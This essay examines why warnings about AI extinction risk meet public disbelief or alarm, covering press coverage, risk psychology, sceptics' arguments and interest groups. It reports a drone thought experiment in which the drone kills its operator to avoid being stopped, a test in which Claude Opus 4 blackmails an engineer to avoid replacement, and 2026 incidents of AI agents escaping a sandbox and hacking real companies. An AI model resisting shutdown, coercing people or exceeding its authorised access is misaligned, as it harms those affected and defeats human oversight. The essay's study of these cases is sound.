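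In the second case the event had not happened at all. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused it permission to fire, which lost it points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send instructions. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, wrote this up as a simulated test, under a heading about whether Skynet was already here. Headlines about a rogue drone followed in early June. The Air Force denied it had run any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

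The thought experiment is a military version of the off-switch argument. The argument does not depend on the scenario having happened, and Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible. But reporters had presented the scenario as a real event, so many readers would naturally have rejected the argument when they learned that the event had not happened. The mistake came from Hamilton and his hosts, so the press was not mainly to blame.

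The third case was a real experiment, one of the tests in a long safety report that the AI company Anthropic published with its new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The model worked as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed".

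That is accurate but incomplete. Anthropic had deliberately left the model little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement, and reported that when the model had more options it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to managers. A month later the company reported similar behaviour in leading models from several other developers, again in invented scenarios. A reader who saw only the headline might think that chatbots were blackmailing real engineers, and one who then heard that the test was artificial might dismiss it as a stunt or marketing. Neither would know that Anthropic ran the test to find out what a model would do under pressure before anyone gave it access to a real company's email.

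Fuller reporting would have helped in all three cases. It is less clear that the headlines caused readers to dismiss the warnings. Some readers probably became more cynical after a correction, and others may have missed it and stayed frightened.

### Habits of the newsroom

Critics of the coverage trace these problems to reporters' ordinary working habits. Reporters need an event to write about, and an argument that Steve Omohundro was already giving in lectures in 2008 is not an event. It gets covered when something else happens, such as a film release, a software upgrade for a famous physicist, or a letter whose signatories include celebrities, and the coverage then focuses on the famous person. The same habit encourages reporters to treat a routine change to an experiment as a dramatic shutdown. Because the catastrophe hasn't happened, it gives reporters no events to cover, so stories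 tend to be about odd chatbots and alarming remarks.

When the press covers AI companies as drama, a reader can follow a story closely and still learn very little about what the company might do wrong. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back. OpenAI was unusual in having a non-profit board whose first duty was to humanity rather than to investors, so the affair was a practical test of whether such a board could restrain an AI company. Much of the coverage was instead about who was gaining or losing power and who had betrayed whom. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, offer a small piece of evidence for this. They used software to find clusters of related words in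 newspaper articles about AI up to mid-2024. For the cluster they labelled "OpenAI", the five nearest words included "ousted" and "altman", and none concerned safety.

Reporters also often pair one believer with one sceptic. The BBC followed Hawking with Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and believed that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". Readers learn from such a pairing that experts disagree, but not what they disagree about. Carpenter's view was closer to Hawking's than the format suggests. Later in the article, he says that we can't know whether a machine more intelligent than us would help us, ignore us or "conceivably" destroy us.

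## The view that people misjudge dangers without precedent

Better reporting would do only limited good if people struggle to take this kind of danger seriously however they hear about it. Supporters of the second explanation think people judge familiar dangers such as fires tolerably well but misjudge dangers nobody has lived through. Yudkowsky (2008), one of the first people to warn about AI, made this case about human extinction generally in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply the same psychology to AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want public pressure for regulation and are trying to explain why years of warnings about extinction have not produced a mass movement.

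### Memory, growth and numbers

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because words that begin with K come to mind more easily.

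What people read and remember also affects how they judge danger. Yudkowsky describes a 1979 study in which Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. People's errors in estimating how often different causes kill correlated closely with the papers' selective reporting (0.85 and 0.89). Yudkowsky also cites research showing that people living on flood plains often refuse even heavily subsidised insurance and treat the worst recent flood as the worst they need to plan for. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so on this view people will underestimate the chance of one.

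Films complicate this prediction. Most people can easily picture a robot uprising because they have seen one on screen. By Tversky and Kahneman's reasoning, that should make an uprising seem more likely, but those who blame films for the ridicule of AI warnings expect it to seem less likely.

People also underestimate anything that grows by doubling. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. The system will manage 8-hour tasks after one year, 64-hour tasks after two and 512-hour tasks after three, which is about three months of full-time work. Someone who sees a gain of 7 hours in the first year and expects the same gain every year will predict 22 hours after three years, which is too low by a factor of 23.

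In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development feel unrealistic. But the growth in the experiments continued by definition. A person who expects AI progress to slow down may be making a wrong forecast without miscalculating exponential growth.

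People's feelings also respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. In a study that Yudkowsky recounts, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people react to human deaths in the same way, a warning about eight billion deaths will hardly move them more than a warning about a few thousand.

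Yudkowsky goes further and suggests that extinction sets off a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child remark that humanity may not deserve to survive. This attitude seems rare. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that about 7% of Americans in two surveys thought extinction within a century would be good. About two-thirds thought it would be bad, and a quarter thought it would be neither.

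### Thoughts of death and other people's calm

According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and colleagues proposed in 1986, people protect themselves from the knowledge that they will die by holding on to their self-esteem and the beliefs of their culture. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" (adapted from the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares) will catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss it.

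The evidence for this inference is weak. In a 1989 paper that they cite, Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues asked 22 American judges to set bail in an invented prostitution case. Judges who had first written about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. This suggests that thinking about death made them enforce moral rules more harshly, but it doesn't show that people ignore information about danger. *Many Labs 4*, a later attempt by 21 laboratories to repeat another experiment from the same tradition, found no effect. Avoidance also doesn't fit easily with the large majority who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival.

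Better evidence supports the view that people look to others before deciding whether to worry. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley had smoke come through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two of the researchers' assistants, who had been told to ignore it. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that AI has no equivalent of a fire alarm, meaning a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everybody to react at once. A society of privately worried people could appear calm for years because each person takes the others' calm as reassurance. If so, the calm might end quickly once prominent people began to act worried.

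### Judging how bad extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, came closer to AI risk than the studies of birds and smoke by asking people about human extinction, though without naming AI as the cause. In a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody.

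Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80% of people dying as worse, and everyone dying as the worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The first difference involves more immediate deaths. But humanity could recover if 80% died, so only the second difference includes the loss of every future generation. Someone who chooses the second difference regards extinction as uniquely bad.

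Different participants saw different versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. Another reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and the last told them that survivors would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The 1,251 British and 855 American participants were spread across all five versions.

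| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Promise of a very good future | 77% | 67% |

All the increases over the basic question were statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the American sample. Results were similar among Oxford students, 37% of whom found extinction uniquely bad on the basic question and 77% when the future was very good. Among 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad on the basic question. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future, and that this could partly explain why society spends so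 little on preventing extinction.

It can't be the whole explanation, because someone who cares only about people alive today still has good reason to fear an AI that would kill them all. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that 78% called extinction bad and that participants felt strongly about preventing it (an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). Philosophers also disagree about how much future generations matter, so choosing the first difference isn't clearly a mistake. The reminder may simply have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. But people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that some of the others might change their minds with more thought.

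### Slovic's research predicts alarm

Slovic, who helped count the deaths reported in newspapers, later became a leading researcher on how people perceive risk. He found that people often fear new dangers more than experts do, which is the main difficulty for the view that people are too calm about them.

*Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* describes the method. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as how new each was and whether people ran the risk voluntarily. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so researchers could summarise most of them with two dimensions:

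- **Dread** is high when people fear a hazard and think it uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* also includes danger to future generations.
- **Unfamiliarity**, which researchers usually call "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

Nuclear power scored close to the extreme on both. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic reported that college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of the 30, while experts ranked it 20th. An AI system that nobody could control would seem to have every feature on the two lists. This research therefore seems to predict public alarm about AI, although it is supposed to explain why the public is indifferent.

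Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Slovic's two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, to AI. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards. Generative AI was the only one rated high on both dimensions, as one would expect from Slovic's research. But the workers rated AI and internet browsing the least risky overall, well below malware and stolen passwords. For all seven hazards, ratings of overall risk were related to dread but only weakly to unfamiliarity, so novelty may add less to fear than the comparison with nuclear power suggests.

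The definition of AI that the workers read mentioned tools such as ChatGPT that produce text and images, but not loss of control. People who find such tools useful may also rate them as safe. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that people tend to see more useful technologies as less risky, a pattern that earlier researchers found in several fields. It also reports that academic AI experts perceive lower risks from AI than the public does, the same gap Slovic found for nuclear power. Nuclear experts could compare their judgements with accident records, but no such records exist for existential risk from AI, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the experts or the public are closer to the truth.

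### Grave but not urgent

Supporters of the second explanation can reply that people may find a danger dreadful when asked about it and give it little weight the rest of the time. Slovic's participants, like poll respondents, rated hazards that researchers had put in front of them. Dread is also separate from judged likelihood. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread but consider fairly improbable.

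Coleman and colleagues provide the best evidence for this reconciliation. In March 2024 they asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues from most important (1) to least (8). Reducing the risk of extinction ranked 5.3 on average, behind healthcare (2.6), poverty (2.8), education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%. But the rankings for extinction varied more than if everyone had ranked it at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

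The reconciliation describes these answers well, but they may not result from a misjudgement. Coleman and colleagues tried to correct two possible errors. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should become society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a danger to a city of one million people, to make them notice how much larger extinction is. This lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not significantly change how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as education.

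In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training taught people to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities didn't change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people without the training. The training may have been too brief. People may also put healthcare first, even if they grasp large numbers, because they care more about present suffering or doubt that anyone knows how to prevent extinction.

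These surveys were about extinction from any cause, and all predate the warnings of 2026. The reconciliation also explains only why people give the risk low priority, not why they disbelieve or ridicule warnings about it.

### When concern changes quickly

People who give a danger low priority now may not always do so. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) try to explain why some small accidents cause enormous public reactions while some large dangers cause almost none. They compare society to a stereo receiver. Scientists, reporters, campaigners and friends all pass on news of a danger, and each can amplify or weaken the signal. The public reaction then has further effects, such as new regulation or a collapse in sales, which may provoke more reactions.

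Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter rules and greater opposition to nuclear power, and reactors around the world operated less. By contrast, the public showed little interest in smoking or indoor radon, which are well-documented causes of death.

How much an event alarms people depends partly on what they think it reveals, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because everybody understands trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system can cause great alarm if people take it as proof that nobody understands or controls the system. Slovic lists the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* among the events with high signal value. Arguments between experts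 can also raise concern by making people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. If so, newspapers that paired a believer in AI risk with a sceptic may have worried readers more than they reassured them.

AI attracted attention without any such accident. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, studied Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 and found that people associated the risk of AI mostly with existential risk. This association became popular after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk's and Hawking's remarks made the news. Neri and Cozman attribute it to experts' public statements, since there had been no disaster to react to.

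A vivid accident could have a larger effect, but the theory doesn't predict which accidents will. General opinion of AI hardly changed after the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents attacked real organisations' computer systems. Kasperson and colleagues presented their work as a framework for further research, and left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions. Until it does, the framework can explain a surge of concern or a lack of one equally well after the event.

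### Assuming that the warnings are right

Critics object that these explanations assume, rather than show, that people misjudge the risk. A psychologist can call someone's calm a bias only if they know that calm is the wrong response. To check people's answers, Tversky and Kahneman could count the words with K in third place, and Wagenaar and Sagaria could calculate the next number in the series. Nobody can do the same for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. If that chance is tiny, people who give it little attention are judging well, whatever mental shortcuts they used.

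This objection applies to Trippenbach and colleagues. They write that logical analysis and leading experts support the claim that AI poses existential risks, and suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. They don't consider whether some of those people have heard the argument and found it weak. Meier and colleagues (2026) explicitly limit their study of how people perceive AI risk to underestimation and denial, so it can't show how often people overestimate the danger.

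Critics could just as easily use psychology against the people who give the warnings. Someone who spends years among colleagues who expect a catastrophe also takes cues from other people and has many vivid scenarios in mind. In *Know yourself*, a guide to biases in the study of existential risk, Harack asks readers not to use the names of biases to attack other people's arguments. Yudkowsky similarly cautions in his chapter that anyone who suspects an opponent of bias should first show what the opponent has got wrong about the facts.

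The objection is weaker where people contradict themselves, because an observer can see the contradiction without knowing the true risk. In a 2022 survey of 185 Americans, Coleman and colleagues found that 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be to justify this, 71% gave a figure above their own estimate of its likelihood. These shares add up to 134%, so at least 34% of the sample said both that reducing the risk should be the top priority and, in effect, that extinction wasn't likely enough for that. Some of them may have agreed with the first statement only because it sounded responsible. The contradiction doesn't show which answer was mistaken, so it is no better evidence that the public is too calm than that it is too worried.

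## The view that scepticism is a fair judgement

Many critics of the warnings know the field, have heard the argument, and still think extinction too unlikely or too speculative to worry about. They think this judgement is correct and doesn't need to be explained by bias. They published much of their case in autumn 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10%.

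Few of these critics think AI is harmless. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies, expects AI to cost lives and wants more regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, accepts that AI could spread disinformation, disrupt the internet and perhaps help somebody to build a biological weapon. The critics object to forecasts of extinction, and give four arguments: the probabilities are not based on measurements, earlier forecasts failed, the people giving the warnings gain from them, and building AI does not qualify anyone to predict what it will do to society. Each argument has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

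### Probabilities without measurements

Sceptics argue that nobody should rely on a probability unless it has a basis such as past frequencies, a tested model, or a forecaster's record of accuracy on similar questions. An insurer, for example, can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting the houses that burned down. Sceptics say that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI have no such basis, so they only express how worried somebody is.

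Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that researchers have put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. Ball complains in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at his number. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, calls such figures "prophecies" and says that every one of them depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who largely agrees with Coxon, declined to give CNN a single figure. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he said that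 a percentage makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

Such figures are very sensitive to guesses, as in Carlsmith's six-step argument. If someone gives every step the same probability, assuming the earlier steps have already happened, and multiplies the six together, the result is 26% at 80% per step, about 8% at 65%, and less than 2% at 50%. No experiment can determine whether 50% or 80% is right for a step such as the complete disempowerment of humanity, but using 80% instead of 50% at every step makes the final figure about 17 times as large.

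The usual reply is that an unmeasured risk isn't necessarily small. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the percentages guesswork, but thinks it would be unwise to discount the fears completely. Prasad, a physician who isn't very worried about AI, says it is hard to know whether the chance of the usual disaster scenarios is 10%, 1% or less than 0.00001%. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the lowest figure is right and gives the highest a 10% chance of being right. She should still put the chance of catastrophe at about 1% (0.9 × 0.00001% + 0.1 × 10%).

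A sceptic can answer that the same calculation would make any invented disaster look serious if somebody gave it a high enough number. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" and compares it to aliens landing tomorrow. He takes the technology itself seriously, and has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence.

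The dispute therefore depends on whether any evidence justifies giving the high figure some weight, and there is more such evidence for AI than for aliens. Uuk and colleagues found loss of control weakly plausible on the basis of experiments. Vermeer and colleagues at RAND looked at three ways AI might cause extinction (nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate) and concluded that the threat "cannot be ruled out", although anyone attempting it would face major obstacles. The sceptics are right that Hubinger's 10% is not based on measurement, but neither is any claim that the chance is negligible.

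### Forecasts on both sides

The second argument is that people who make bold claims about AI have often been wrong, and that a group with a poor record deserves less trust the next time. Ball recalls that some of the field's founders in the 1950s expected machines to think like people within a couple of decades. A computer didn't beat the world chess champion until 1997, and that computer had been built specifically for chess. Marcus's March 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of "doomers" (a mocking name for people who expect an AI catastrophe) have been wrong "nearly without exception". Prasad draws a parallel with the geneticist Francis Collins, who promised that by 2015 doctors would use patients' genes to choose their blood pressure pills.

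These examples are good reasons to doubt confident dates, but they are about when a technology would arrive or start to work. The periods covered by the recent extinction forecasts have not ended, since Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that prominent figures in technology gave a very similar warning in March 2023, in an open letter that called for a pause. Three and a half years without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against that warning. If the chance of extinction were 10% over a decade and spread evenly, people would survive the first three and a half years about 96% of the time, and more often if the danger grew as systems improved. The record of extinction forecasts can also contain only misses, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

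Forecasts of slow progress have also failed, some within a year or two. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander, a blogger who takes AI risk seriously, discusses several by Pinker, a Harvard psychologist. In 2022, language models couldn't reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander argued that larger models would manage it, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4, released the following year, did it easily. In 2023, Pinker noted that models couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

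Alexander chose these examples during a quarrel, and some of his evidence is weaker than he suggests. He writes that an OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) reported in late September that the work had not been through scientific review and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still considered the problem unsolved. The example of the trophies is minor by comparison, but nobody disputes the result.

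Marcus has published enough detail for readers to check his record. His March essay includes a passage he drafted in the summer of 2025, arguing against people who expected AI to match humans within two or three years. He wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models acted without human intervention. He also saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists and technologists except in menial work such as completing lines of code. About a year later, hundreds of AI agents coordinated a break-in at another company. The break-in undermines one of his reasons, but not yet his conclusion. He predicted that the weaknesses he listed would not all be fixed within 24 to 36 months, a period that runs until at least the summer of 2027. He also wrote that even 10 or 20 years would not be a long time to prepare.

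Other sceptics rely on a description of the technology instead of a forecast. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow has called AI "just a word guessing program". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticises much of the political left for treating this description as settling what AI will ever be able to do. It doesn't, because a program that guesses the next word well enough can write working computer code, and code can do things in the world. The forecasting record on both sides supports doubt about anyone's timetable, but it can't show that the danger is imaginary.

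### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack in a sealed environment with no internet access. The agents got out, and Kantrowitz describes how hundreds of them coordinated to exploit weaknesses in the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a goal in the test. Shapira, in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, lists coverage of Anthropic's similar admission later that month that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three companies' systems during security tests.

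Sceptics blame the companies. Ball reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, believes OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and accidentally left a route to the internet. She adds that the operators could have switched the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. The *Los Angeles Times* commentary goes further and says that such systems are still under their handlers' control.

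That last claim is too strong. An off switch gives people little control if nobody is watching. OpenAI did want its agents to hack, but only inside the test, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. According to *Internazionale*'s summary of his argument, the essayist Richard Seymour says that the programs merely did what people had set them up to do, and that a language model has no will of its own. This is compatible with the researchers' argument, which depends on a program having a mistaken target, not on it having a will. Mitchell's point about carelessness does not count against the warnings either, since many of them assume that companies in a hurry will be careless.

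The incidents also answer the objection that evidence of misbehaviour comes only from artificial settings, because the agents entered real companies' systems. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. They do not show that the agents would have got out with the normal safeguards on, that they would have resisted attempts to stop them, or that they had any aim that would outlast the test. In Carlsmith's argument, they support the claim that developers may deploy badly aligned systems that look useful, but they are almost no evidence about whether such systems could disempower humanity. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might wipe people out, he pointed to the OpenAI hack, and Ball rightly objects that the hack doesn't explain this. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* suggests a disaster much closer to what happened, in which an AI system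 might take over the electricity grid of the Pacific Northwest and lock the engineers out. They would probably regain control, but the takeover could do a lot of damage first.

### Warnings as advertising

Seymour thinks that stories of AI escaping control help the companies that built it. He calls this "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in *You're Doing It Wrong* (Vinsel, 2021). Criti-hype is criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims about a product and repeats them as something to fear. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives Doctorow's example. Meta tells investors that its technology is extremely good at making people buy things, and a critic who warns that Meta has built a "mind-control ray" is repeating that claim.

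Applied to AI, the argument is that saying a product could end humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and that investors and customers pay for power. Because the people giving the warnings work for the companies that receive the money, sceptics conclude that listeners should discount what they hear. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour says that insiders who talk of extinction mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. He adds that companies even use the danger to justify building faster, arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise get there first.

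People were more suspicious because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* put Anthropic's projected value at $2 trillion. According to the *Los Angeles Times* commentary, a leaked draft of Anthropic's prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". The commentary considers whether this was "doom-bragging", but admits that the company may just have been prudent. Amodei had already talked about the danger in public, so leaving it out would have raised questions.

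Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the argument. He argues that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it, because a technology powerful enough to destroy civilisation also seems capable of everyday tasks such as answering emails. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and Ball, Marcus and Prasad also accept that many of the people giving the warnings believe them.

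Kantrowitz replies that, as marketing, the warnings would be "a massive failure". Politicians responded by calling for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Serazio's own research also suggests that companies choose a different message when they pay for advertising. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and empowerment.

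But a warning can excite investors and alarm politicians at the same time, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) says that whenever doomers raise the alarm, investors put in billions more. To show that the alarm caused this, Marcus would need to know how much they would have invested without it. They may have invested more because the products had improved.

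Some people who warn about AI risk have no product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Yudkowsky and Soares run a research institute. They may have other incentives. Kantrowitz points out that whistleblowers can win book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups. But those rewards don't depend on an AI company's share price.

A motive weakens a warning as evidence if it makes insiders more likely to give the warning even when the danger is not serious. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and that insiders would warn about a serious danger 90% of the time. If they would give the same warning only 30% of the time when the danger was not serious, hearing it should raise her estimate to 25%. If the hope of profit would lead them to give it 90% of the time either way, her estimate should stay at 10%. Even then, the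 motive is no reason for her to think the danger less likely than she did before.

The marketing argument is therefore a good reason not to believe in the danger just because a company's staff say so. It does not affect the parts of the case that outsiders can check, such as the off-switch calculation or the break-in at Hugging Face. Some of the companies' fiercest critics have reached a similar view. A day after publishing Seymour's essay, the same socialist magazine ran a reply by Leigh Phillips, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer likewise argue that dismissing AI as hype does not help people understand it.

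### Whose expertise counts

The premise of the fourth argument is that building a technology and predicting its effect on society take different kinds of knowledge. Even an honest engineer with nothing to sell may know little about wars, epidemics or governments. Forecasts of extinction depend heavily on the second kind of knowledge, but the people quoted in the news mostly have the first. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He says journalists listen credulously to people from the industry and either ignore the critics or confine them to a slot for sceptics.

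Marcus accepts that Coxon, who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, could report what people there believed, but considers him less qualified to say that they were right. Marcus has never seen anyone who expects extinction explain convincingly how a superintelligent machine, even one with a motive, would kill every person. He thinks the best attempt is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but finds it weak.

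Prasad's discussion of engineered viruses shows what other kinds of expertise can add. An AI would have to make a virus both deadlier and more contagious, then prevent evolution from favouring milder strains. The Omicron variant of Covid-19, which was less deadly than earlier strains, outcompeted them by spreading faster. A virus that killed people long after they had passed it on would face less pressure to become milder, so Prasad hasn't shown that the task is impossible, only that being good at mathematics or coding would not be enough.

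People who fear extinction can reply that a system much more intelligent than any human might find a way to kill everybody that no human expert has thought of. That is possible, but nobody can test it, and it doesn't help us estimate how likely such a method is. A better reply is that an existential catastrophe need not kill everybody, so showing that extinction would be very hard to cause does not rule one out.

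Sceptics have to meet the same standard. Marcus studies the mind and Serazio studies the media, and neither is an authority on how armies or epidemics behave. Nobody is an expert on all six of Carlsmith's steps, but AI researchers do know more than most people about how hard it is to build systems that reliably do what their makers want, which is one of them. In the post that gave his estimate, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system and was not clearly on track to have one. His percentage is a guess about the future of the world, but he knows the state of Anthropic's alignment research from his own work.

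## The view that interested parties promote disbelief or alarm

Investors, politicians and donors, like the staff of AI companies, have an interest in what the public believes about AI risk. Investors and politicians may lose money or influence if voters demand strict rules, and donors who fear a catastrophe may pay to spread their concern. According to the fourth explanation, such people deliberately shape opinion, and many listeners adopt disbelief or alarm from a source they trust. Some supporters of this view blame industry money for the disbelief, and others blame philanthropy for the alarm.

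### The comparison with tobacco

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, raised the possibility of organised doubt about AI in two papers in 2018. The first is about people deliberately sowing doubt to avoid regulation of AI or protect research funding, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the second. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018), the second paper, draws a parallel with tobacco companies, which began spreading falsehoods in the 1950s to avoid regulation. Fossil fuel and chemical companies later did the same. In 2006 a US court ruled that nine tobacco companies and two trade organisations had conspired to deceive the public about the link between smoking and cancer.

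The tobacco companies only had to make the science look unsettled, not prove that smoking was safe, and reporters who quoted "both sides" helped them. Such doubt can outlast a correction. In experiments that Baum describes, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been no chemicals. They accepted the correction but still named the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story.

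In Podchaser's *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, a co-author of the book *Merchants of Doubt* says she first became suspicious when she learned that four physicists who had attacked climate science had also attacked the research on tobacco. They had worked on weapons and rockets during the Cold War, and none was a climate scientist.

AI companies have a similar reason to resist regulation, and the danger is uncertain enough that they could easily spread doubt about it. In 2018, Baum saw "only hints" that they were doing so.

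The comparison fails because the science of superintelligence is less settled. Tobacco companies disputed a link between smoking and disease that the evidence clearly supported, whereas Baum acknowledges there is "rather little consensus" about superintelligence. An AI executive who says experts disagree about extinction is telling the truth, whatever his motive. Baum also doubts that a court case like the one against tobacco companies would work for AI, because nobody can establish the correct information as rigorously.

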